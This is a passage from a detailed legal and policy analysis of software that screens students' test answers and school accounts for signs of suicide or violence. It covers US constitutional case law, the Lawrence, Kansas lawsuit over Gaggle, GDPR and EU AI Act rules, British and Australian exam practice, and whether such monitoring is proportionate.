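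Another line of cases allows searches without individual suspicion when the government has a "special need" beyond ordinary law enforcement. In Vernonia, Oregon, disciplinary referrals had more than doubled during the 1980s, and athletes were leading the local drug culture. The school district required all student athletes to agree to urine tests, and each week it drew 10% of their names at random for testing. The Supreme Court upheld the program after weighing the students' privacy interest and the character of the intrusion against the seriousness of the problem and the likelihood that testing would help. It also said that a school doesn't have to choose the least intrusive search available.

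The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pottawatomie County v. Earls* (2002) extended this reasoning to an Oklahoma district that tested students in all competitive extracurricular activities, though the district had much weaker evidence of a drug problem than Vernonia did. But the danger has to be real. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Court struck down Georgia's drug tests for candidates for state office because the state had shown only a hypothetical hazard.

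A search that begins with good reason can still go too far. In *Safford Unified School District v. Redding* (2009), officials in Arizona suspected a 13-year-old girl of bringing prescription-strength ibuprofen to school. The Supreme Court held that they could search her backpack and outer clothing but could not make her pull her underwear away from her body, because nothing suggested that the pills were especially dangerous or that she had hidden them in her underwear.

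The special-needs exception also does not cover a health program that gathers evidence for the police. In *Ferguson v. Charleston*, a 2001 case from South Carolina, a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The hospital ultimately wanted the women to get treatment, but the Court rejected the program because its "immediate objective" was to produce evidence for law enforcement and police had taken part at every stage.

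### A submitted test answer

A state could argue that screening a test answer isn't a search, since the student has already handed the essay over to be read. A student could reasonably reply that the patients in *Ferguson* had also handed over their urine for a legitimate purpose, and the Court still treated the drug tests as searches. She could say that she submitted her essay only to have her writing scored. The comparison is imperfect, because scorers have long reported alarming essays, and because a urine test, unlike an essay, reveals something that the patient never chose to disclose.

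Even if the screening is a search, a court would probably uphold it under *Vernonia*. The software reads only what the student wrote for an outside reader during the test, and reviewers see one or two answers in a thousand. Preventing suicide is at least as serious a need as keeping drugs out of school sports. The evidence that screening helps is thin, but the Court in *Vernonia* thought it self-evident that keeping athletes off drugs would address a drug problem they had largely caused. A judge might just as readily assume that finding a suicidal student helps.

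Two features of the Oregon program would help a student's lawyer. First, the athletes had chosen to play sports, whereas a state test is usually compulsory. This may not matter much, because the U.S. Supreme Court treated the school's custody of children as central and compared the urine tests to the vision and hearing checks that schools already do. Second, the program protected the athletes' confidentiality. The laboratory didn't know whose samples it was testing, only a few administrators could see the results, and the district kept them for no more than a year. A state could copy most of these limits. California's searchable archive of alerts, for which ETS gives no deletion date, falls short of them.

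Police involvement is the main constitutional risk. A principal who reads an alert, believes that a student is about to shoot someone and calls 911 is not running a program to collect evidence. The state would have a much weaker case if it copied every alert to the police or let detectives help write the rubric. The more a rubric covers offenses instead of danger, the harder it is to argue that the monitoring is meant to help. Washington State's education office, for example, lists "criminal activity" among the things its testing software should find.

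*Ferguson* also distinguishes hospital employees who come across evidence during routine care from those who set out to obtain it. A human scorer who notices a threat while marking resembles the first group. A state that runs software to find such passages has chosen to search, so it has to justify its purpose.

The *T.L.O.* test governs any search that follows an alert. If a student writes that he has his father's gun in his backpack, the school clearly has reason to open the backpack. A gun in a ghost story would not be reason enough if the official knew what the assignment was. An essay about drinking beer would not be grounds for reading all of a student's private messages, because *Safford* requires that a search be no more intrusive than the danger justifies.

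### An unshared draft

Scanning a school account serves the same need to prevent suicide but is much more intrusive, because it extends to unshared drafts at any hour and for years. In *Vernonia*, the Court noted that legitimate expectations of privacy depend partly on where a person is, such as at home. A student typing in her bedroom therefore has a stronger claim to privacy than one taking a test, even though she is using the school's account.

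The Lawrence district says that students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on platforms the school provides. The Supreme Court has not settled this question, even for adults. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a California police department read the text messages on an officer's work pager. The Court avoided deciding how much privacy he had, but upheld the search because the department had a legitimate work-related reason and had kept the search limited. Investigators looked at two months of messages and removed those he had sent off duty, limits that round-the-clock monitoring lacks.

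Consent may not help the district much either. Students in *Earls* who objected to the testing could give up the activity, but no student can give up all written work. Sending weekend alerts straight to the police also makes account monitoring more like the testing in *Ferguson*, though a school could answer that it wants an officer to check on the student, not to collect evidence. A court could accept the purpose as legitimate and still find the scope excessive. It might, for example, allow scanning of shared documents during school hours but reject scanning of private drafts at night.

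### The lawsuit in Lawrence, Kansas

The Lawrence case could produce the first real answer on whether the Constitution limits the monitoring of student accounts. The school district signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023 and began using its software that November. In May 2024, a lawyer for students who opposed the monitoring told the district to stop. The district refused, and in July the school board renewed the contract, according to The Budget (2025), the Lawrence High School student newspaper, whose editor later became a plaintiff. On August 1, 2025, nine current and former students sued the district, its board and an assistant principal in federal court.

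The complaint accuses the district of "drag-net searches and seizures" of students' work without any suspicion of wrongdoing. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025), it alleges that Gaggle removed art and journalism students' work and the photography class's pictures, that administrators made one student describe every image in her portfolio, and that students recovered their work only after months of effort. The complaint also alleges that Gaggle frequently intercepted messages in which students were asking teachers, counselors or parents for help. If that is true, the software was delaying some of the messages it was supposed to bring to an adult's attention. The students want money damages and an order to end the monitoring.

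The district denies violating anyone's rights. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* (2025), the district says all its searches were justified, consensual or a response to special circumstances such as emergencies. It also denies censoring anyone and says the monitoring served student safety under the Children's Internet Protection Act. That law requires schools that receive certain federal internet subsidies to monitor children's online activity, but it expressly does not require anyone to track an identifiable user. Congress also cannot authorize a search that the Fourth Amendment forbids.

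Two weeks after the students sued, they were also disputing whether the newspaper, The Budget, could report on the lawsuit. The principal of Lawrence High School had forbidden the coverage, according to the students' court filings, and the district lifted the ban the same day. A union representative then warned the editor that a story could have consequences for the newspaper's faculty adviser. The students asked for an emergency order to protect the newspaper and the adviser.

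Judge Kathryn Vratil refused the request on August 19. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2025), she noted that the district had already withdrawn the ban and that nothing showed it planned to impose another. She declined to hold the district responsible for the union representative's remarks, and pointed out that Kansas law already protects advisers who refuse to censor students. The Budget then published its story.

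### What the judge has decided

On April 8, 2026, Vratil narrowed the case but let its main claims continue:

- She removed the school board, because it is not a separate legal entity from the district, and two school administrators.
- She dismissed claims by students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitors them.
- She held that switching from Gaggle to ManagedMethods did not end the dispute. Apart from the switch, she wrote, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior".
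- She allowed the First and Fourth Amendment claims to proceed against the district.

Reports differ on the graduates' claims. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* says the judge dismissed them. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026) specifies that she dismissed their claims for injunctive and declaratory relief (a court order or a formal statement of rights). That would leave them free to seek money for past searches.

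The court did not find the monitoring unconstitutional. As reported, the district's motion was mostly about who belonged in the case and whether a live dispute remained, so the fact that the constitutional claims survived is little evidence of their strength. The ruling on ManagedMethods may help other students, since a district could otherwise escape a lawsuit by changing suppliers.

The students' clearest victory concerns public records. On October 30, 2025, two student journalists asked the district for documents about the switch to ManagedMethods. Kansas law requires a response within three business days. The Budget (2026) reports that the district quoted a fee of $12,815 three months later and then missed a court deadline in April.

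Vratil ruled in June that the district had not acted in good faith. The superintendent had testified that concern for student privacy was one reason for the delay, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. The documents the district eventually released included students' email addresses. In July the judge set the district's payment to the student plaintiffs at $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*, 2026).

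The case was still going on at the end of September, with a jury trial scheduled for January, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026). No later ruling seems to have appeared by early December 2026. So the court has decided that the district broke the records law, but not whether Gaggle's scanning was a search, was reasonable, or interfered with the newspapers.

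### A records case in Texas

Outsiders seeking records have had less success in Texas. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, asked the Grapevine-Colleyville school district for records about its AI monitoring of school laptops and tablets. The district withheld key information, citing exemptions in state law. The institute sued in March 2025, and a year later the trial court ruled for the district without a trial. The institute's *Knight Institute v. Grapevine-Colleyville Independent School District* lists the case as concluded.

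The case was about public records, but the outcome also affects constitutional claims. A court applying *Vernonia* considers how well a search works, and families can hardly argue that point if the district keeps its results secret. Students who sue over the monitoring itself are better placed, because they can demand relevant documents from the district as part of the lawsuit.

### When is dark writing a threat?

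The First Amendment does not protect "true threats", which are serious statements that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making a true threat, prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. A student who writes about a murder in response to a horror-story prompt would rarely meet that standard.

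A private draft is even less likely to be a true threat, because the writer hasn't communicated it to anyone. In *Porter v. Ascension Parish School Board* (2004), a federal appeals court considered a Louisiana boy's drawing of an armed attack on his school. He had kept it at home, but two years later his younger brother took the sketch pad to school. The court held that the drawing was protected speech because the boy had never meant to communicate it. By the same reasoning, a draft does not become a threat when software copies it out of a student's account, though the school can still check whether the student is all right.

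Under *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), schools can also punish speech that isn't a crime if they reasonably expect it to cause substantial disruption. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the Supreme Court told courts to be more skeptical when a school punishes what students say off campus, but it left room for schools to deal with threats. It is unclear whether a draft typed at home in a school account counts as on-campus speech.

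*LaVine v. Blaine School District* (2001) is the best-known case on dark creative writing. James LaVine, a high school junior in Washington State, showed his English teacher a poem whose narrator shoots his classmates and thinks about killing himself. The school already knew about LaVine's earlier suicidal thoughts, trouble at home and a report that he was stalking a former girlfriend. It expelled him as an emergency measure and let him return after a psychiatrist evaluated him. A federal appeals court upheld the expulsion based on the poem together with everything else the school knew. A school that expelled a student solely because of a software alert would have a much weaker defense.

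The court also ruled that the school could not keep negative documentation about the poem in LaVine's file once it had decided he was not a threat. That ruling is a good argument against keeping log entries on harmless test answers, as Utah's Jordan district does. However, the decision doesn't bind courts in Utah, and a neutral entry might not count as negative documentation.

Calling a piece of writing fiction does not always protect the student. In *Ponce v. Socorro Independent School District* (2007), the court that had decided *Porter* sided with a Texas school over a student's notebook describing plans for a Columbine-style attack. The student said it was creative writing, but he had told a classmate about it. That made the danger harder to dismiss than in *Porter*, where the drawing was old and had been kept in a closet.

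An arrest can do harm even if no court ever rules on the case. In April 2007, a week after the mass shooting at Virginia Tech, Allen Lee, an 18-year-old in Cary, Illinois, wrote an essay for a creative-writing class that had told students to write whatever came to mind without censoring themselves. His essay mentioned stabbing and a dream about shooting people. His teacher reported it, police arrested him for disorderly conduct, and the Marine Corps dropped him as a recruit. Prosecutors abandoned the charges the following month, so no court decided whether the First Amendment protected the essay. The adults had not agreed beforehand on what "without censoring" meant, and monitoring software would not have fixed that.

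### Can monitoring itself violate free speech?

Students who merely feel inhibited by monitoring would probably lose a First Amendment case. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people suing over the Army's surveillance of civilian political activity needed to show a specific harm or a threat of one, not just a chilling effect from the program's existence. A student who avoids a subject in a state test because software will read it would face the same obstacle. The Lawrence students allege much more than inhibition, including deleted files, intercepted messages and interference with their newspapers.

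Student journalists have an additional concern, because their accounts may contain interview notes and the names of confidential sources. In Lawrence, editors argued that Gaggle was collecting this material from their Google Drives. They relied on the First Amendment and the state's shield law, which protects reporters' confidential sources. They also relied on the Kansas Student Publications Act of 1992, which lets student journalists decide what goes into a school-sponsored newspaper, with narrow exceptions. Kansas is one of 18 states with such a law, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Lawrence HS censors student journalists after they sue district* (2025). Under the First Amendment alone, a school can censor its newspaper for any legitimate educational reason.

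It is uncertain how far a shield law helps here, because such laws mainly stop courts and officials from forcing reporters to reveal their sources, and software can copy a reporter's notes without forcing anyone to reveal anything. Even with a shield law, a source who knows about the software may decide not to talk.

Administrators agreed in 2024 to exempt student journalists from Gaggle. The plaintiffs allege that the district never honored the agreement, while the district said in 2025 that it no longer monitored journalism students. A jury may have to decide who is right. An exemption that was honored would protect reporting, but monitoring could then miss signs that a student reporter was suicidal. Student newspapers could avoid some of the problem by keeping confidential notes outside school accounts, if the school lets them. Response screening hardly affects reporters, because they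 don't keep interview notes in their answers to state writing tests.

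## What do European and British rules require?

European data protection law would probably let a public exam board screen students' answers for signs of danger without asking for consent, if national law supports the task and the board assesses the risks first. The EU's AI law doesn't ban software that reads only text. The government expects schools in England to monitor what students do online, but British exam boards rely on human examiners to notice alarming responses. No European court or regulator seems to have ruled on software that screens exam answers, so applying the general rules to it is partly a matter of judgment.

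### An exam board under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data across the European Union (EU), and Britain kept a close copy when it left the EU. If a public exam board in an EU country ran a program like Cambium's on 500,000 essays with a review rate of 0.1%, reviewers would read 500 essays. At the base rate and recall that Ormerod and colleagues reported, about 59 of those would be alarming responses and 441 would be false alarms.

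The GDPR applies because an exam answer is personal data. The EU's Court of Justice settled that in *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a case about an Irish trainee accountant who wanted to see his exam paper.

The board first needs a legal basis. Consent has to be freely given, which is hardly possible in a compulsory exam, and according to the GDPR's preamble, public authorities should not rely on it where they have much more power than the individual. The usual alternative is Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks carried out in the public interest, but a law has to lay down the task. If the board's statute covers only setting and marking exams, a general child protection law might be enough, but a clause about screening would be much safer.

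Another legal basis covers protecting someone's "vital interests". It would justify a phone call about a student who has written a suicide note, but it is poorly suited to scanning half a million essays by students who are nearly all safe.

Under Article 21, students can object to processing that relies on a public task rather than on consent. The board must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override the student's interests. A danger to children's lives may well be compelling, but the board would have to answer each objection.

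The second step is to check whether the program produces health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The definition includes mental health, so a flag for suicidal thoughts probably qualifies, although a flag for bullying may not. False alarms probably count too, because the Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that the protection of sensitive data doesn't depend on whether the information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though a customer might be buying for someone else. A strict regulator could argue that a low score is also health data, because it suggests the student is well.

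Article 9 bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. The most suitable exception, "substantial public interest", again needs a law, which must be proportionate and contain specific safeguards. The vital-interests exception applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, which is doubtful for a 17-year-old. Flags for threats may also involve data about criminal offences, which Article 10 restricts separately. The board can't write these laws, so the decision to screen belongs largely to the national parliament.

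Third, Article 22 limits decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A flag that only sends an essay to a reviewer probably has no such effect. An automatic message to the school that leads to an interview and a call home probably does. The reviewer also has to exercise real judgment. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A reviewer who forwarded every essay above a certain score would therefore do little to keep the board outside Article 22. Cambium's reviewers evidently exercise more judgment than that, since they rejected nearly nine in ten flags in 2022–23.

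Finally, the board must complete a data protection impact assessment before it scans the first essay, because it would be using health data on a large scale. Article 35 requires the assessment to cover:

- what the board will do with the data and why;
- whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
- the risks to students;
- the measures that will reduce those risks.

This board would have to explain why 441 false alarms are acceptable, who will receive the alerts, when it will delete them, and whether the software company may train its next model on them. It would also have to seek the views of students or their representatives where appropriate. If a high risk remained, it would have to consult the data protection regulator before going ahead.

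Regulators enforce this step against schools. In 2024 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex for using facial recognition to take canteen payments without first completing an assessment. The school had also treated parents' failure to opt out as consent, although most of its students were old enough to decide for themselves.

### Does the EU AI Act ban it?

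Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioral characteristics. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists "inferring emotions from written text" without biometric data among the practices the ban doesn't cover. A program that looks for despair in an essay, using only the text, therefore seems to fall outside the ban.

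The ban can apply, however, if the software examines how the student writes or speaks. It covers emotions inferred from keystrokes, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, and from voice patterns. It also covers intentions, as the law firm Freshfields notes. A company could therefore scan the transcript of a spoken answer for suicidal statements, but it couldn't generally infer suicidal intent from the student's tone of voice. The Commission reads the exception for medical or safety reasons narrowly and doesn't extend it to general monitoring for stress or depression.

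Article 5(1)(d), another ban that could affect screening for violence, forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of their personality. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a police tool that rates children's risk of future violence partly by the ratings of their siblings and friends. The ban applies mainly to law enforcement and to those acting for it or under a legal duty to make such predictions. A program that flags a written threat for a person to read is very different from the police tool. A school system that combined essays with family background to rank students by dangerousness for the police would be much closer to it.

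### Is it high-risk?

AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk are legal but have to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The class depends on a system's intended use, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Annex III of the Act lists four uses in education:

| High-risk use in education | Does response screening fit? |
|---|---|
| Deciding on admission or assigning students to schools | No |
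| Evaluating what students have learned | No, though the engine that marks the essays does |
| Assessing the level of education a student should receive | No, unless alerts influence placement |
| Detecting prohibited behavior during tests | Only if the program also looks for rule-breaking |

A program that only looks for students in danger therefore seems to fall outside the list. This is odd, because being sent to the principal's office over a screening error can be worse than losing a few points to a marking error.

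The last category is the easiest to fall into by accident. AQA, a large British exam board, warns that it may treat offensive or inappropriate content in students' work as malpractice. If an EU exam board had a similar rule and used its screening program to enforce it, the program would arguably be detecting prohibited behavior. The company's use of human reviewers would not change the program's classification, because the Commission's draft guidelines give human involvement no effect on a system's class, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

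Some systems on the list can avoid the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk of harm. According to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, this exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's health or behavior. A program that scores students' writing for severe depression would probably count as profiling.

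The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June (Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The EU then postponed the rules through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 and covers education (the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The requirements for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and systems already in use by then may qualify for a grace period (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

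The delay doesn't affect the GDPR. An AI system that the Act doesn't ban may still be unlawful under data protection law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. For a tool that reads only text, the GDPR is likely to be stricter than the Act.

### Private life and children's rights

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain as well as the EU countries, protects private life and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with this right only if the law allows it and the interference is necessary for a purpose such as protecting health or preventing crime.

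The European Court of Human Rights gave its fullest account of monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu's employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account for answering customers. It then recorded his messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and fired him for using the account privately. Although he knew that the company banned personal use, the Court found a violation because the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages. The Court held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

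National courts now have to consider six things:

- whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring began;
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results;
- whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be stronger for reading content than for logging traffic;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the employee as a result;
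- what safeguards the employee had.

These factors come from a workplace dispute, but a school, like an employer, has power over the people it monitors and owns the accounts they use. The Lawrence district's argument that students can expect no privacy on a school platform would therefore be weak in Europe. Exam screening does well on the second factor because it lasts a few hours and a person reads only a small share of the answers. It does badly on the first if nobody tells the students.

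The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child goes further in its General Comment No. 25 (2021), writing that digital surveillance of children should not happen "routinely, indiscriminately or without the child's knowledge" and that children should have a right to object to it in schools. Round-the-clock scanning of every account is hard to reconcile with this standard. Screening every exam answer is also routine and indiscriminate, though on a much smaller scale. The comment isn't binding, but it interprets a treaty that every UN member except the United States has ratified. That treaty also obliges governments to protect children from abuse.

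### What England expects of schools

English schools have less choice about account monitoring than American ones. *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, the government's statutory guidance on child protection, requires schools to have "appropriate filters and appropriate monitoring systems", as quoted in *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026). The latest edition, which took effect on 1 September 2026, requires schools to review these systems every year, according to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026). Senior leaders now have to take part in the reviews, according to Browne Jacobson's *KCSiE 2026*.

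This doesn't oblige a school to scan every draft. The Department for Education's standard, *Filtering and monitoring*, describes filtering as preventive because it blocks harmful material before a student sees it. Monitoring shows staff what students are doing, and the department's examples range from teachers watching screens in class to software on each device. A primary school where children use tablets only in lessons could reasonably rely on teachers rather than software. The guidance concerns online safety on school systems, so it doesn't require anyone to screen exam answers.

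British data protection law is more explicit about child protection than the GDPR. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets an organization use health data without consent to protect someone under 18 from harm, if asking for consent would be unreasonable or would defeat the purpose. The use must be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, and the organization needs a written policy. The imagined EU board would have to ask its parliament for a law like this.

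The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added another ground by making the safeguarding of children a "recognised legitimate interest". An organization that relies on this ground no longer has to weigh its own interest against the child's, though the processing must still be necessary. Public authorities can't use the ground for their official tasks, so it is open to a charity or company that runs exams but not to a state school doing its ordinary work. An organization that uses it must still meet the separate condition for health data. The Act also relaxed the limits on automated decisions, but largely kept them for decisions based on health data.

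The Information Commissioner's Office has tried to reassure staff who worry about breaking these rules. It states in its safeguarding guidance that data protection law doesn't prevent organizations from sharing information to protect a child, and that failing to share it can do more harm. This covers what to do with an alarming response someone has already found, but not whether to search every answer for one.

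### What British examiners do

The people who mark British exams look for signs of danger in students' answers. Eight exam boards, including AQA and Pearson, have adopted common principles through JCQ, their joint council. When a student discloses a danger in a written answer, the board formally reports it to the school or a child protection authority and asks for confirmation of receipt. Pearson's *Safeguarding children and adults at risk policy* expressly covers disclosures on an exam paper. None of these documents mentions screening software.

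AQA has described its procedure in the most detail. Examiners learn what to look for and send worrying papers to the board's safeguarding lead, Becki Hinchliffe, a former probation officer. In *Safeguarding children and assessment marking*, Hinchliffe (2023) wrote that she assesses around 5,000 referrals in an eight-week exam season, and AQA's *SLT Conference* (2026) gives the same figure for a year. Over eight weeks, that is about 125 every working day. AQA's *Exams Officers support April* refers to a safeguarding team that sorts them. One person working alone would have less than four minutes for each.

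English Language exams produce the most referrals because they include creative writing. Examiners report open disclosures of self-harm and suicidal thoughts, chaotic or paranoid writing, doodles, and signs of forced marriage or radicalization. An American screening program that scans only typed text would miss the doodles. AQA's *Safeguarding issue report form* (2022) tells examiners who fear for someone's immediate safety to call 999, the emergency number, without delay.

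When a concern seems justified, Hinchliffe sends a copy of the script (the completed exam paper) to the school's safeguarding team. If the team doesn't confirm receipt, or the student has no school, she contacts the police or the local authority. This procedure is better designed than those in California and parts of Oregon, where the alert goes first to someone whose main job is running tests. AQA also asks schools to label coursework if they have already dealt with a disclosure in it, which should spare some students a second interview.

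An examiner may not reach a paper for weeks, as with human scoring in America. Students sit most of these exams in May and June, and AQA now asks schools to provide emergency contacts for the summer break. AQA's referral counts, like Cambium's alert counts, don't show how many students got help, because Hinchliffe doesn't ask schools what happened.

British exam boards have less need for monitoring software as long as people read students' answers. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, said in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker would break its rules. If Ofqual relaxed that position, the boards would lose their human markers, as Texas did.

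### Australia's writing test

Australia also relies on human readers. About 2,000 markers, most of them practicing or retired teachers, marked more than a million answers to the national writing test in 2025, according to the *NAPLAN 2025 Technical Report* from ACARA, the national authority in charge of the test. Children take the test, NAPLAN, in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9. Every student had to write a story that year, so markers must often have had to decide whether a frightening passage was fiction.

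ACARA discloses how it handles alarming responses in one part of the program, the trials of possible questions it runs at selected schools before each test. It tells the families of students in these trials that if a student's writing raises "serious and reasonable concerns" about the student's welfare, it may send a copy to the state authority, which can alert the school. ACARA can't contact the family directly because it can't match the writing to a named child.

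The notice for the real test, which far more children take, contains no such warning. ACARA's *NAPLAN student privacy notice* says only that the authority will disclose personal information where the law authorizes it or its legal obligations allow it. In Victoria, the notice in VCAA's *2026 NAPLAN Handbook for principals and NAPLAN coordinators* (2026) is similarly general. It gives assessing and reporting on learning as the main purpose of collecting students' answers, and allows other disclosures with consent or where the law requires or permits them. A marker who reads that a child is being beaten could probably report it under the Victorian wording, but a parent would have to read the notice very closely to expect such a report. ACARA could fix its main notice by copying in the warning from its trial notice.

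## When is the monitoring proportionate?

Screening the answers to a compulsory state test is probably proportionate if a trained person reviews every flag and the school can respond the same day. Round-the-clock monitoring of school accounts is much harder to justify on present evidence, and routinely sending its alerts to the police at night is not justified. These are ethical judgments based on a four-step test that British judges use when a public body interferes with a fundamental right, and a court might decide differently.

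### The four steps

The UK Supreme Court restated the test in 2025, in a case about British sanctions on the businessman Eugene Shvidler after Russia invaded Ukraine. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) sets out the four questions, which apply to monitoring as follows:

| Step | Question | Evidence a school or state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Is the aim important enough to justify interfering with a fundamental right? | A list of the dangers it wants to find, and how common they are |
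| Suitability | Is there a rational connection between the monitoring and the aim? | How many students in danger the software finds, and what happens to them afterward |
| Necessity | Would a less intrusive measure achieve the aim as well? | How many of the same students other measures would find |
| Balance | Is there a fair balance between the individual's rights and the general interest? | How many students the monitoring affects, how badly its mistakes hurt them, and how many it helps |

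The aim has to be specific, or nobody can check the other steps. In their 2021 report for the Future of Privacy Forum, Collins and colleagues reject "saving lives" and "improving student mental health" as too general. A better aim would be for an adult to speak to every student who writes about a current plan for suicide on the same day they write it.

Whether monitoring is proportionate depends largely on who has to prove what. In the Shvidler case, the UK Supreme Court gave ministers a lot of leeway because they know more than judges about foreign policy and national security. A school could claim similar leeway over how to look after a distressed student, but it has no special expertise in judging whether a company's software works. The European Data Protection Supervisor is stricter in its guidelines for lawmakers (EDPS, 2019). It advises against even proposing a measure until someone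 has proved it necessary, and requires an assessment of how well existing measures work. Most schools already rely on teachers and friends to report worries, but probably few have measured how many students this misses.

The evidence must also be current. The British court judges a measure by its effects at the time of the hearing, even if officials adopted it years earlier. A district that bought monitoring software in the emergency of 2020 would therefore have to justify it by its current effects.

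### A death and a conversation

Supporters of monitoring argue that missing a student at risk is far worse than questioning a student about a joke, because a school can apologize for the questioning but cannot undo a death. On this view, a few hundred awkward conversations are worth having to save one life, even if most alerts are false.

This reasoning works only if a false alarm leads to nothing worse than a conversation. For the Tennessee girl, it led to a strip search and a night in detention, and an apology can't undo an alert that reveals a student's sexuality to a hostile family. Most missed alerts don't end in a death either, because very few students who write about suicide die by it. Schools can limit the harm from a mistake by controlling what their own staff do, and the argument is convincing only for schools that have done so.

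Supporters can also argue that it is wrong to ignore a plea one has received. A student who types "please help me" into a state test has sent those words to the state, which can hardly avoid responsibility by replacing the human scorer with a machine that doesn't look for them. This argument doesn't extend to an unshared draft, which the student has sent to nobody. Anyone who happens to see a plea in a draft should act, but that duty doesn't justify searching every draft, just as the duty to help a neighbor you hear screaming doesn't justify putting microphones in the neighbor's house.

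Critics reply that nobody has shown that the monitoring helps. Collins and colleagues call self-harm monitoring "an unproven technique", and there is still no controlled trial. Schools do many sensible things without a trial, such as asking teachers to report a worrying essay, but the evidence should be stronger where the intrusion is greater. Weak evidence may be enough to justify monitoring a two-hour test, but not several years of private drafts and searches.

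Critics also object that monitoring disturbs many students for each real case it finds, but this objection is much weaker for test screening than for account monitoring. Students never hear about flags that Cambium's reviewers reject, and the company sends only one or two alerts a year for every 1,000 students. If Gaggle monitored six million students in 2024–25, it sent about 80 alerts for every 1,000, around 60 times as many.

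Account monitoring also places the greatest burden on students who already have the least privacy, because their only device is the school's. Hurkadli and Stewart add that schools attended mainly by Black and brown students are more likely to use surveillance technology. Supporters could argue that these students may have the most to gain, since those who can't afford a private computer often can't afford a private therapist. That argument depends on alerts reliably leading to care, but Collins and colleagues warn that contact with official mental health services can also bring in the child welfare or justice system, and that many of these students would rather turn to friends or people in their community.

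### Could something less intrusive do the job?

Schools have several alternatives to monitoring, and each would find a somewhat different group of students.

The most direct approach is to ask students how they are. In an article for counselors, the National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC, 2025) describes two questionnaires that screen for suicide risk. The Columbia scale has a short version of two to six questions. CASSY has a bank of 72 questions, and the student's earlier answers determine which one comes next.

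Questionnaires can identify far more at-risk students than test screening does. *Feasibility and importance of universal suicide screening in a pediatric emergency department* reports that one large department screened 17,332 patients aged 10 to 18 and rated 7% of them at high risk. Among patients who returned within six months, those at high risk were 15.5 times as likely as those at minimal risk to have a suicide attempt. Schoolchildren are presumably healthier, but if even 3% were at high risk and 60% of a school of 1,000 took part, the questionnaire would identify 18 students, while test screening would produce one or two alerts.

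*Stakeholder Attitudes Toward the Implementation of School-Based, Universal, Mental Health Screening* is the source of the 60%. It covers 15 schools that screened students with consent, most of which got caregivers' permission for around that share of students. The researchers then asked the students for their own consent, and a counselor or psychologist was available during the survey. Asking for consent respects families far more than a hidden scan does, but it leaves out around four students in ten, probably including some whose parents have something to hide.

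Asking everyone also seems to get more students into treatment. *A scoping review of suicide prevention interventions for Latinx adults* describes SHIELD, a randomized trial that compared giving every student a depression questionnaire with schools' usual practice of referring the students they were worried about. Universal screening roughly doubled the odds that a student would start treatment for depression. But in the European SEYLE trial, professional screening did not significantly reduce suicide attempts.

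A visible "I need help" button in the test would be the least intrusive option, because only students who pressed it would hear from anyone. No state seems to have published a trial of one. Some students would press it as a joke, and some in serious danger wouldn't press it. A state could add the button while continuing to screen answers, then count how many students with confirmed alerts had also pressed it. If nearly all of them had, the screening would be hard to defend.

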